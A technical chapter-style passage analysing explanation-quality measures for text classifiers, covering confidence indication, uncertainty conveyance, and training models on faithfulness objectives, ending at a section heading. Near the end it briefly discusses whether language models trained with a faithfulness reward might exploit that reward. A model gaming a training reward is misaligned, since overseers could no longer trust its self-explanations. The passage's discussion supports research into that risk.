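As with faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues print one random baseline per dataset for all three networks. On e-SNLI without up-sampling, every method has a higher error for the LSTM (0.118 to 0.163) than the baseline does (0.087). A regression can always predict the average, so real explanations should hardly ever do much worse than random ones for the same network. The e-SNLI baseline therefore probably comes from a different network. On the film reviews, the baseline matches most of the CNN's results almost exactly, including the largest errors, so it probably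 comes from the CNN.

### Why Shapley value sampling does well

Atanasova and colleagues expected Shapley value sampling, LIME and Occlusion to do well, because these methods compute their scores from changes in the model's confidence. For Shapley values, one can even derive the confidence from the scores.

The Shapley values for a class always add up to the model's output for the text minus its output for a baseline input, such as a text in which every word is blank. Suppose the output is a probability and there are two classes. The model gives the predicted class a probability of p for the text and b for the baseline. The other class then has 1 − p and 1 − b, so

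distance = (p − b) − [(1 − p) − (1 − b)] = 2(p − b).

The confidence is therefore p = b + distance/2. If b is 0.5 and the distance is 0.9, the confidence is 0.95. With K classes, the mean differences add up to (p − b) × K/(K − 1), which is 1.5(p − b) for the three labels of e-SNLI.

The paper doesn't say whether the researchers explained probabilities or the raw outputs z that the network converts into probabilities. With raw outputs, the two-class distance is the difference between the two outputs, minus the same difference for the baseline, which we can call c. The confidence is then

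p = 1 / (1 + e^−(distance + c)).

This is the curve that logistic regression fits, with a = c and b = 1, so the regression could in principle recover the confidence exactly.

Subtracting one class's scores from another's also helps with raw outputs. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, citing earlier work, that adding the same quantity to every class's output changes each class's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores for a single class can therefore contain a component that has no effect on the prediction. The subtraction cancels this component if the scores still have their signs, but not if the L2 norm has already removed the signs.

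#### Why the error isn't zero

One reason is that the baseline probability depends on which class the model predicts. Suppose the blank text gets a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". A review classified as positive with a confidence of 0.9 has a distance of 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4. A review classified as negative with the same confidence has a distance of 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2. The regression's only input is the distance, so it can't predict 0.9 for both. Fitting a separate regression for each predicted class would solve this.

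The baseline output may also vary with the length of the text. With three classes, the regression also uses the maximum and minimum differences, which don't follow the sum rule and can add noise.

#### Which other methods follow the rule

The model's confidence can almost be read off a LIME explanation, because the coefficients of LIME's linear model plus a constant should roughly equal the model's output for the intact text. But the constant differs from text to text, which limits how well the sum of the coefficients alone predicts the confidence.

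Occlusion has no such rule. When the evidence is redundant, its scores can be close to zero even though the model is almost certain, as in Delaunay's medical note with two warning signs.

Plain gradients do not depend on the size of the output. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the raw output is the same for every text, whether the model is sure or undecided. Multiplying the gradient by the input changes this. Jeong and colleagues use an exact decomposition for networks built from ReLU units:

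output = gradient × input (added up over all the input values) + a contribution from the biases,

where the biases are constants that the network adds inside its layers. For example, a unit that computes 2x + 1 outputs 7 when x is 3. The gradient times the input is 2 × 3 = 6, and the bias contributes the remaining 1.

This probably explains the surprising result for InputXGradient with the mean. The study's CNN consists of ReLU units, max-pooling and linear layers, so the decomposition applies to it. Averaging each word's vector only divides the total by 300, which the regression can undo. The decomposition fails for BERT, which contains other kinds of operations, so InputXGradient loses its advantage there. The L2 norm does not preserve the sum, even for the CNN.

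The CNN on film reviews comes close to a controlled experiment on this. Of the nine variants, only InputXGradient with the mean (0.071) and Shapley value sampling (0.085) clearly beat random saliency's error of 0.160. The other seven have errors between 0.156 and 0.161. The two that beat it are also the only two whose scores add up to the output, apart from the baseline or the biases. This suggests that the researchers explained raw outputs rather than probabilities, for which the decomposition doesn't hold.

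### Does the property test the explanation or its construction?

An explanation method that always gives the whole score to the first word would do at least as well as Shapley values on confidence indication, even though its scores don't show which words the model used. For a review that a model classifies as positive with a confidence of 0.95, and a baseline of 0.5, it gives the first word, "The", a score of 0.45 for "positive" and −0.45 for "negative". Every other word gets zero. The saliency distance is 0.9, from which the confidence can be calculated exactly.

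Shapley value sampling can have a milder version of the same problem. The usual procedure adds the words one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the output. Even with a single order, these changes add up to the full change in the output, but the scores of individual words may still be mostly noise. For example, if either of two words is enough for the prediction, whichever is added first gets nearly all the credit.

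Confidence indication therefore tests the total of the scores, and a method can guarantee the right total by design. This makes it a poor way to choose between methods that follow the sum rule and methods that don't, since the result is largely known in advance. It also can't replace a removal test, whose result depends on how the method distributes the total among the words.

The property is still useful to the reader of an explanation, even though the method's formula guarantees it. If the scores add up to the output, large scores on one side mean that the model was sure about the text. An explanation that uses the L2 norm can mark the right words but gives little indication of how sure the model was.

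The benefit depends on how a developer displays the scores. Atanasova and colleagues rescale the scores in their example explanations to run from 0 to 1, a common choice for coloured highlights. If the developer rescales each text separately, the top word looks equally strong whether the model's confidence was 0.97 or 0.55. Readers also usually see the scores for only one class, while the regression uses the scores for all classes. A method can therefore do well on this measure and still mislead readers about the model's confidence.

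### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Low confidence can have two causes. The review "It is a film" contains no evidence of sentiment, whereas "The plot drags but Streep is superb" contains evidence for both labels. The confidence may be close to 0.5 for both reviews. The saliency distance may also be close to zero for both, since the scores for "drags" and "superb" in the second review cancel when added.

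Jeong and colleagues separate the two causes in image classifiers. Their networks output an amount of evidence e for each of K classes, and the probability of class k is

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / (total evidence + K).

"Vacuity" measures missing evidence as K / (total evidence + K), where K is the number of classes. With two classes and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 1/2 and the vacuity is 2/2 = 1. With nine units of evidence for each class, both probabilities are 10/20, again 1/2, but the vacuity is only 2/20 = 0.1. "Dissonance" measures conflicting evidence. Jeong and colleagues' method draws a separate map for each measure, showing which parts of an image lack evidence and which contain evidence for competing classes.

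The method needs a network trained to output evidence, so a developer can't apply it directly to a classifier like those in the 2020 study. But signed saliency scores contain some of the same information. In the Streep review, "drags" and "superb" would have large scores with opposite signs, while all the scores for "It is a film" would be small. If the regression took the absolute sizes of the scores as a second input, it could distinguish the two cases, although it might not predict the confidence any better.

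### Confidence is not correctness

Confidence indication measures how well an explanation reflects the model's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure calibration, researchers usually group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Unlike measuring confidence indication, this requires the correct labels.

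Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on 100 reviews but gets only 70 right. An explanation method that conveys the 0.95 perfectly will score well on confidence indication, but its readers will trust the classifier too much. Salvi and colleagues likewise note that showing a probability next to a label can mislead if the model isn't calibrated. The 2020 study doesn't report the calibration of its models, so the errors above don't show whether its explanations would help people spot wrong predictions.

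A developer can often improve calibration without retraining the model. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the raw outputs by a constant T chosen on labelled data. In the two-class example, T = 3.5 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing any predicted label. Shapley values for the raw outputs shrink by the same factor, so explanations computed after scaling have scores consistent with the new confidence. The confidence a language model states in words is a separate quantity and has its own calibration problems.

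Calibration describes averages, so a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong about a particular case. Salvi and colleagues describe a classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training images of malignant lesions. A good explanation of such a prediction would give the ruler a large score, and the size of that score would indicate the classifier's confidence. A dermatologist could also see from the score's location why that confidence was misplaced, but confidence indication doesn't test for this.

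### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Some methods explain the model's uncertainty directly instead of inferring its confidence from an ordinary explanation. Those that Schiller and colleagues evaluated use the variance of each feature's scores between runs with part of the network switched off. This uncertainty differs from the confidence discussed so far, because a network that outputs 0.6 in every run has low confidence but no variance.

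The approach also depends on the scores in each run adding up to the output. When they do, the variance of the output equals the variances of all the scores plus the covariances between them. The method reports only the variances, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from features' scores varying together.

Schiller and colleagues introduced a property called conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty in the model shows up in the scores of the features that cause it. They measured it in two ways. The first makes one feature unusual and checks whether its rank in the explanation improves. For the wine data, they set one measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its average and computed

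relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank.

A feature that moves from eighth place to second scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75.

The second measure, uncertainty conveyance similarity, compares the explanation with a calculation of what it should be. Suppose the network switches off each hidden unit with probability q. Switching off unit j removes its activation aⱼ, and the variance of that change is q(1 − q)aⱼ². If Jᵢⱼ is how steeply the score of feature i changes with aⱼ, the variance of that score should be roughly

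q(1 − q) × (sum over all units j of Jᵢⱼ² aⱼ²).

The measure is the similarity between these calculated variances and the observed ones. It assumes that the scores change linearly as units switch off, which may be a poor approximation for large activations.

Schiller and colleagues trained their networks with five-fold cross-validation and explained 100 test inputs per fold. They added randomness by switching off either units (dropout) or individual connections (dropconnect). The table gives the results for the wine data, where higher is always better.

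| Explanation method | Rank improvement, dropout | Similarity of ranks, dropout | Similarity of ranks, dropconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.715 | 0.875 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.719 | 0.899 | 0.983 |
| InputXGradient | 0.719 | 0.689 | 0.983 |
| SHAP (Shapley value sampling) | −0.498 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| LIME | −2.012 | 0.156 | 0.119 |

The average rank improvement over 11 features would be 0.73 if the altered feature always moved to first place, −2.02 if it always moved to last place, and −0.65 if its new rank were random. The first three methods therefore put the altered feature first almost every time. SHAP ranks it little better than chance would, while LIME puts it last almost every time. The paper doesn't explain LIME's result. One possibility is that LIME's altered copies vary an extreme feature more widely, so the regression estimates that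 feature's coefficient more precisely and the score varies less between runs.

SHAP and LIME have the worst conveyance here, although Shapley value sampling and LIME were among the best methods for confidence indication. These results are compatible because SHAP's scores can add up to the right total in every run even if the division among features is mostly sampling noise, which the variance reflects. As with stability, this therefore tests the measures rather than providing a fair test of SHAP and LIME.

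On the handwritten digits, the rank improvement was negative for every method, from −0.144 to −0.440. Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches in each image, and they suspect this may not have been a suitable change. The formula also weights a drop more heavily than the reverse rise, since moving from second place to fourth scores −1 but moving from fourth to second scores only 0.5. A negative average therefore doesn't mean most patches moved down.

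#### Low agreement between the metrics

The two conveyance measures are barely correlated across individual inputs. On the wine data, their rank correlation ranged from −0.106 to 0.087, depending on the method. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of conveyance. That may be right, but low correlations are also expected when a method scores near the top of the scale on almost every input, because its scores then vary little. Both measures, however, rank SHAP and LIME below the other three methods.

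Schiller and colleagues also tested whether different explanation methods do well on the same inputs. One of their eight metrics, the removal test, replaces the features that supposedly cause the most uncertainty and checks whether the uncertainty falls. It was the only metric to show strong agreement on the wine data (0.821), where the other seven reached at most 0.293, but its agreement fell to 0.036 on the digits. Replacing features can also create new uncertainty, because the altered input is out-of-distribution. The test also barely separated the methods on the wine data. Lower areas are better, and the first three methods had areas of 1.115 to 1.124, compared with 1.209 to 1.219 for LIME and SHAP.

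## Training a model on the three properties

Researchers can use faithfulness, data consistency and confidence indication as training goals as well as to evaluate a finished model. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova and colleagues trained a classifier that selects its own rationale this way. They tested whether the three properties help a model that already learns from human rationales, and whether the properties can replace human rationales.

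### One model for the label and the rationale

The experiments use three ERASER datasets with whole sentences as rationales. Each has two possible labels.

| Dataset | Task | Training texts | Test texts | Document length in tokens | Share marked as rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Does the document support or refute a claim? | 97,957 | 6,111 | 326 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about the document correct? | 24,029 | 4,848 | 302 | 17.4% |
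| Movies | Is the review positive or negative? | 1,600 | 200 | 774 | 9.35% |

BERT takes the claim or question and the whole document as input. A marker token precedes the claim and each sentence, and BERT computes a vector for every marker. The model uses each sentence's marker vector to compute that sentence's score for the predicted label, between 0 and 1. Sentences that score at least 0.5 form the rationale, except on FEVER and Movies, where the model keeps only the highest-scoring sentence because a text can have several alternative rationales. The model uses the claim's marker vector to compute label probabilities, which it multiplies by the sentence scores to get the final prediction. Atanasova and colleagues do not explain how they reduce many sentence scores to one factor per label.

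Training minimises the sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the label and one for the rationale. The rationale loss is −ln of the probability the model gives to the annotators' choice. For a sentence scored 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if annotators marked it and 2.30 if they didn't. Atanasova and colleagues add a term for each property they want to train, without weighting the terms.

The multiplication is meant to make the label depend on the rationale. In probabilities, the model assumes that

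p(label, rationale | text) = p(rationale | text) × p(label | rationale),

so that once the rationale is known, the rest of the text adds nothing. But BERT computes each vector from the entire input, so the label can still depend on sentences outside the rationale. The system of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola avoids this because its encoder receives only the selected fragments. The joint model has no such guarantee, so its faithfulness has to come from training.

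### Turning the properties into training objectives

#### Faithfulness

The faithfulness objective is a removal test that runs during training. The model treats each sentence score as a probability and draws a random selection, so a sentence with a score of 0.7 gets in 70 per cent of the time. It then predicts the label twice more, once from the selected sentences and once from the unselected ones. For a single text, the reward is

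reward = S − C − |share of sentences selected − λ|.

S is 1 if the selected sentences lead to the original prediction and 0 if they don't. C is defined the same way for the unselected sentences. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the share selected moves away from a target λ.

Suppose the model selects 4 of 10 sentences and λ is 0.5, which makes the penalty 0.1.

| Selected sentences keep the prediction | Unselected sentences keep the prediction | Reward |
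|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| No | No | 0 − 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0 − 1 − 0.1 = −1.1 |

The two middle rows get the same reward for different reasons. If each part alone gives the same prediction as the full document, the document probably contains the evidence twice, or the model doesn't need the document. If neither part does, the necessary evidence is probably split between them. Like the masking curve, the reward is unaffected by any fall in probability that leaves the label unchanged.

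Each sentence is either selected or not, so the reward has no gradient with respect to the scores. Atanasova and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The algorithm multiplies the reward by the gradient of the selection's log-probability, which makes well-rewarded selections more likely. For a selected sentence with a score of 0.7, that gradient is 1/0.7. The product is 1.29 for a reward of 0.9, which raises the score, and −0.14 for a reward of −0.1, which lowers it.

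They tried λ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and chose 0.5. All three are well above the share of the text that people marked, which is between 9 and 20 per cent. The sparsity penalty therefore pushes the model towards much longer rationales than the human ones it is also learning to reproduce.

#### Data consistency

For data consistency, the model masks K random words, scores the sentences again and pays a penalty equal to the absolute change in the scores. If three sentences score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 before masking and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 afterwards, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. K is 10 for FEVER and MultiRC and 1 for Movies. (The value 1 is not among the settings of 2, 5 and 10 that Atanasova and colleagues list as having tried.)

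Atanasova and colleagues chose absolute differences over squared ones because masking sometimes hits an important word, and then the scores should change. With squaring, the penalty for a change of 0.8 would be 64 times the penalty for a change of 0.1, instead of 8 times.

This objective penalizes any change in the rationale, even if the model processed the masked text differently. It is therefore cruder than the saliency version of the property, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's activations. A model could also avoid the penalty by giving every sentence the same score in every text. The loss on human rationales prevents this, but there are fewer safeguards when a model is trained without them.

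#### Confidence indication

For the third objective, a linear layer predicts the model's confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores. The penalty is the absolute error of this prediction. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have a maximum of 0.9, a minimum of 0, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If the layer predicts a confidence of 0.85 and the model's actual confidence is 0.97, the penalty is 0.12.

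Training can reduce this penalty in two ways without improving any explanation. The model can change its confidence to suit the sentence scores, which Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge as a side effect. The linear layer can also predict nearly the same value every time, a problem that the 2020 diagnostic study addressed by up-sampling. Up-sampling does not appear in the description of the training objective.

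### Results with human rationales

The table shows F1 scores in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Rationale F1 measures agreement with the human rationales.

| Training | FEVER: rationale | FEVER: label | MultiRC: rationale | MultiRC: label | Movies: rationale | Movies: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales only | 93.9 | 89.3 | 78.3 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 87.4 |
| + data consistency | 94.4 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.7 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
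| + faithfulness | 93.3 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 89.1 |
| + confidence indication | 93.8 | 87.9 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 89.9 |
| + all three | 94.3 | 89.6 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 89.9 |

Data consistency is the only single objective that raised every score. It raised rationale scores by 0.5 points on FEVER and 1.1 points on MultiRC, which are small gains but larger than the standard deviations of at most 0.5. On Movies, faithfulness raised rationale scores most, by 1.1 points, though the standard deviation there is also 1.1. Training on all three objectives together gave about the same results as training on the best one alone.

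The largest gain is in label F1 on Movies, from 87.4 to 90.0. With 200 test reviews, that is about five more correct labels. An ordinary BERT classifier that selects no rationale scores 90.1 on the same dataset, so training on the properties only made up for what the joint model had lost. On MultiRC, the joint model outperformed the ordinary classifier (71.0 against 67.3) even before property training.

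The model's design mattered more than the three properties. An earlier model by Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych reads each sentence separately and selects at most two. Its rationale F1 on MultiRC is 51.4, compared with 78.3 for the joint model without any of the new objectives. MultiRC questions often need several sentences, so reading them together probably explains most of the difference.

Joint accuracy counts a text as correct only if the model predicts the right label and finds a complete rationale. On FEVER, it fell from 80.1 to 75.4 per cent with faithfulness training and to 78.5 with confidence indication. The drop of nearly five points is surprising because faithfulness training changed the label and rationale F1 on FEVER by less than a point each. The model may have made its label and rationale mistakes on different claims more often, leaving fewer claims with both right. Atanasova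 and colleagues suggest that faithfulness doesn't improve the rationales on FEVER because many claims have several valid rationales, but they don't discuss the drop in joint accuracy. On the other datasets, joint accuracy rose from 16.2 to 19.3 with data consistency (MultiRC) and from 59.4 to 62.6 with faithfulness (Movies).

#### A gain that the results don't show

In Atanasova and colleagues' results, training for data consistency improved the rationales by at most 1.1 F1 points, although they write that the gain was up to 2.5. Training on all three objectives improved them by at most 1.3. On Movies, data consistency gave the smallest rationale gain of the three properties, 0.2, yet the paper describes it as the most helpful property on every dataset.

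The version published at AAAI contains the same claim and numbers, as does *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), the doctoral thesis that reprints the paper. The figure of 2.5 points probably belongs to the label results. The paper also gives that figure there, and the label gain on Movies is about that size.

### Did the properties themselves improve?

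Atanasova and colleagues also measured each property on the test texts. They call this a control experiment, since a model trained on a property should score better on it.

Faithfulness is measured by how often the prediction stays the same when the model receives only part of the document. A higher rate is better when that part is the rationale, and a lower rate is better when it is the rest of the document, a measure called "completeness".

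| Dataset | Training | Rationale alone keeps the prediction | The rest alone keeps the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Human rationales only | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| FEVER | + faithfulness | 97.4% | 83.6% |
| MultiRC | Human rationales only | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| MultiRC | + faithfulness | 82.3% | 67.0% |
| Movies | Human rationales only | 94.8% | 92.2% |
| Movies | + faithfulness | 96.6% | 91.3% |

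All six comparisons improved, but the first row matters most. Before faithfulness training, the FEVER model's rationales agreed closely with the human ones, with an F1 of 93.9. Yet the model kept its prediction just as often when the rationale was removed as when only the rationale was left. The rationales were highly plausible but had no special influence on the predicted labels.

Faithfulness training mainly made the rationale alone enough to preserve the model's prediction. On FEVER, it now nearly always is, but the rest of the document also preserves the prediction in 83.6 per cent of cases. Atanasova and colleagues attribute this partly to documents with several pieces of evidence and partly to spurious correlations that the model may have learned. For comparison, random guessing between two labels would preserve about half the predictions, and a model that gave every text the same label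 would score 100 per cent on both measures.

For data consistency, the average change in sentence scores after masking fell by 30 per cent on FEVER (from 3.68 to 2.56), 62 per cent on MultiRC (7.83 to 3.01) and 26 per cent on Movies (2.34 to 1.72). These values may be totals over all sentences or differences between raw scores, since an average difference between scores from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.

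The changes are smallest on Movies, and Atanasova and colleagues infer from this that rationales vary more on short texts. The amount of masking is a simpler explanation. If the test masked as many words as the training did, it hid one word in a 774-token review but ten in documents less than half as long.

The test of confidence indication measured the gap between the model's confidence and the score of its top sentence. The average gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.05 on FEVER, from 0.05 to 0.04 on MultiRC and from 0.12 to 0.05 on Movies. The top score therefore gives readers a better idea of the model's confidence. But the averages don't show how large the gap is for uncertain predictions, and a model could shrink the gap by making both its confidence and the top score high for every text.

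#### Three examples

Atanasova and colleagues show with examples how the objectives change the explanations of individual texts. In one, a MultiRC question asks which colours Lucy used in a picture, and the proposed answer is "yellow and purple". The original model selected two sentences about a purple dress and yellow feathers, plus a third that says only that she draws her family. After data consistency training, the model no longer selected the third sentence.

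One example from FEVER is the claim that Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The original model selected a sentence with the actress's full name and date of birth, which has no bearing on the claim. After faithfulness training, the model selected the sentence that names the role. The rationale improved, but both models refuted the claim with a confidence of 0.99. The original model therefore reached the right answer despite selecting an irrelevant sentence, perhaps by relying on the word "not" in the claim.

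The third example is a film review. Confidence indication training changed the model's prediction from a wrong "negative" to a correct "positive", both with a confidence of 0.99, but did not change the sentence selected as the explanation.

### Training without human rationales

A developer without annotations needs to know whether the properties can replace them. To test this, Atanasova and colleagues removed the rationale loss and trained on the labels, with and without the property objectives. The table gives rationale F1.

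| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human rationales | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Labels only | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| Labels + data consistency | 46.9 | 38.1 | 63.8 |
| Labels + faithfulness | 51.6 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| Labels + confidence indication | 57.5 | 25.4 | 60.0 |
| Labels + all three | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

On FEVER, F1 falls from 93.9 to between 46.9 and 57.5. Two of the three objectives make the rationales worse than training on labels only. On MultiRC, the faithfulness objective lowers F1 by ten points. If 17.4 per cent of the sentences belong to the rationale, a model that picked half the sentences of each document at random would have a precision of about 17 per cent, a recall of 50 per cent and an F1 of about 26. The models trained with faithfulness or confidence indication do no better. MultiRC results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations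 of 3 to 8 points.

Movies is the exception, with each objective adding at least ten points. Faithfulness brings the score to 64.6, about nine points below the model with human rationales. Atanasova and colleagues describe the effect of the properties without human rationales as limited, which is accurate for the other two datasets but understates the gains on Movies. A review's sentiment has to come from its text, so the sentences that affect the label are more likely to be the ones people would mark.

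They offer two reasons for the poor results. First, BERT reads all the sentences together, so information spreads between them and every sentence's vector can contain some of the evidence. The scores then become nearly uniform. This joint reading made the supervised model strong on MultiRC, but without annotations it makes it harder to learn which sentences matter. Second, the objectives don't refer to human judgement, so improving a property need not bring a rationale closer to what people would mark.

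Atanasova and colleagues conclude from this that a model needs human rationales to make the right predictions for the right reasons, but their results support a narrower conclusion because they measure only agreement with people. If a model decides by a shortcut, a faithful rationale should disagree with the human one. We would need the sufficiency and completeness of these rationales to tell whether they were bad explanations or good explanations of a bad model, and the paper reports those measures only for the models trained with human rationales.

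### How much can the model predict from the claim alone?

It is easy to test whether a model takes the shortcut of ignoring the document. A correct verdict on a FEVER claim should depend on the document, so a model that relies on the document should do badly without it. Atanasova and colleagues gave the models they had trained on complete inputs with human rationales only the claim, or for MultiRC only the question and proposed answer.

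| Training | FEVER: F1 | FEVER: accuracy | MultiRC: F1 | MultiRC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales only | 75.6 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| + data consistency | 68.2 | 75.6 | 54.5 | 61.3 |
| + faithfulness | 73.4 | 73.9 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| + confidence indication | 73.2 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| + all three | 73.5 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Human rationales only, complete input | 89.3 | 89.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

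The FEVER model has an F1 of 75.6 without any evidence, only 13.7 points below its score on the complete input. The paper's random baseline scores 26.1, but this exaggerates the model's advantage over chance, because the baseline's accuracy is 37.1 per cent and random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time.

This result may also explain why the faithfulness objective did badly on FEVER without human rationales. When the claim alone determines the label, the prediction stays the same whether the model is given the selected or the unselected sentences, no matter which ones it selected. The reward then reduces to the sparsity penalty, so the model learns how many sentences to select but not which ones. Atanasova and colleagues similarly conclude that the properties bring small gains on FEVER because the label depends so little on the rationale.

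Every property objective lowered F1 in this test, which they interpret as a sign that the models had come to rely more on the document. They single out data consistency and confidence indication as promising ways to reduce such shortcuts. The accuracy figures for data consistency on FEVER weaken this reading, because F1 fell by 7.4 points but accuracy by only 0.1. Without the evidence, the model was right about as often as one trained without the objective, but it favoured one label more strongly, which lowers an F1 that averages over both labels. On MultiRC, accuracy fell by 2 to 3.4 points.

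The models also learned from complete inputs, so a lower score on claims alone could reflect the unfamiliar input rather than greater reliance on the missing document. Training a separate model on claims alone would show how accurately it can make predictions without the documents. Comparing each model's predictions with the correct document and with an irrelevant one would test more directly how much it uses the evidence.

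### Later training on explanation measures

Later work has concentrated on faithfulness. The methods differ in whether training may change the model being explained, the explanation, or both. This matters because a faithfulness score can improve either because the explanation describes the model better or because the model has changed to fit the explanation.

*UNIREX* (2021) trains a task model, which predicts the label, and a separate extractor, which produces the rationale. The objective combines the task loss with a faithfulness loss and a plausibility loss. The faithfulness loss also updates the task model, so the model can learn to depend on the words the extractor selects. This is useful for a developer building a new classifier, but *UNIREX* can't explain a classifier already in use, because the training would replace it with a different one.

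Other researchers train a network's attention weights. Kamp and colleagues report that in 2024 Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Electra, GPT-2-medium and Llama-2-7b with loss terms for criteria such as sufficiency, and that this worked better than other ways of guiding the models. Kamp and colleagues see this as evidence that sufficiency can be useful in training, even though in their own experiments the sufficiency of human rationales did not predict which datasets would benefit from those rationales.

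#### Training a separate explainer

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second network to explain it. This explainer takes an input and returns saliency scores in a single pass. Its training has two parts.

The explainer first learns to imitate existing methods. For text classifiers, Guo and colleagues computed explanations with eight methods, including LIME, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients. They removed near-duplicates and kept only explanations that passed a threshold on each of ten faithfulness measures. During training, they gradually shifted weight from the imitation loss to a second loss, computed by removing sets of words from the input. This loss is lower when the summed scores of the removed words correlate with the change in the classifier's output.

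Guo and colleagues compared the explainer with these methods on 12 combinations of dataset and model. They ranked the methods on each of the ten measures and averaged the ranks, so an average of 1 means first place on every measure. These are the results for six of the nine methods on the four text classifiers, which cover film reviews (IMDb) and news articles (AGNews).

| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, Transformer | AGNews, LSTM | AGNews, Transformer |
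|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

DeepFaith came first on ten of the 12 tasks and tied for first on the other two, which used news articles. But the comparison favours DeepFaith, because Guo and colleagues scored it on the same ten measures they had used to filter its training examples. They also gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten altered inputs per explanation, which is far too few to estimate scores for anything but a very short text.

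Speed is a clearer advantage. For the Transformer on news articles, the explainer takes 0.4 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 26 for Occlusion and 112 for LIME. It is faster because it no longer runs the original model. If a developer updates that model, the explanations will describe the old version until someone retrains the explainer.

Training with both losses worked better than training with either alone. On film reviews with a Transformer, the deletion score was 0.189 with both losses, 0.192 with the imitation loss alone and 0.708 with the faithfulness loss alone. A lower score means that removing the top-ranked words does more damage. Guo and colleagues report that training with the faithfulness loss alone did not converge. This resembles the FEVER and MultiRC results, where faithfulness training also needed good examples to start from, though here the examples came from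 other explanation methods instead of people.

#### Can one explanation satisfy every measure?

Guo and colleagues also prove that one ideal set of saliency scores is optimal on all ten measures at once. This seems to contradict Shanklin and colleagues, who showed that faithfulness measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. The proof assumes that the ideal set exists. For that to be true, removing a set of words with a higher total score must never do less damage than removing a set with a lower total.

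The credit example from Shanklin and colleagues shows that this can be impossible. Credit history and credit use matter only in combination there, while late payments and recent inquiries each count separately. The ideal scores would need to satisfy three conditions:

1. Credit history scores higher than late payments, because removing it changes the output by 4 instead of 3.
2. Credit use scores higher than inquiries, because the changes are 4 and 2.5.
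3. Late payments and inquiries together score higher than credit history and credit use together, because the changes are 5.5 and 4.

Adding the first two conditions contradicts the third, so no set of scores can satisfy all three. The theorem therefore applies to models whose inputs contribute more or less independently. When inputs interact, training on one measure may worsen results on another.

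#### Training language models to explain themselves

Language models can also explain their own answers, and recent work trains them to do so more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports training models with 13 billion parameters on one-word explanations constructed to match each model's own predictions. This raised their faithfulness scores by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 in three settings. Training the same models on the correct labels instead often raised faithfulness by less than 0.01 or reduced it, so better task performance was not enough to make the explanations more faithful.

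Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, uses a faithfulness measure directly as the reward, as the FEVER experiments did with REINFORCE. The method inserts a random word or a hint of the user's opinion into a question and rewards the model for mentioning the insertion when it changed the answer. The measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation, across questions, between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

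Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the answer. The explanations mention 15 of these 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is

φ = (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) / √(25 × 75 × 20 × 80) = 0.58.

A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would show no such association, so it can't raise the score just by writing longer explanations.

After this training, the scores of Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of task they had trained on, and reached up to 0.691 on others. The reward covers only inserted material, so it's unclear whether the models also became more open about influences that were in the question from the start. Training could also change how a model answers, for example by making it less sensitive to insertions. Cheah checked the models' behaviour for signs that they had exploited the reward and argues that they had not, but the work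 is by a single researcher and has not been independently repeated.

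## How the three properties relate to one another and to human judgement

An explanation can do well on one of the three properties and fail the other two. This is easiest to see by scoring deliberately bad explanations.

### Four deliberately poor explanations

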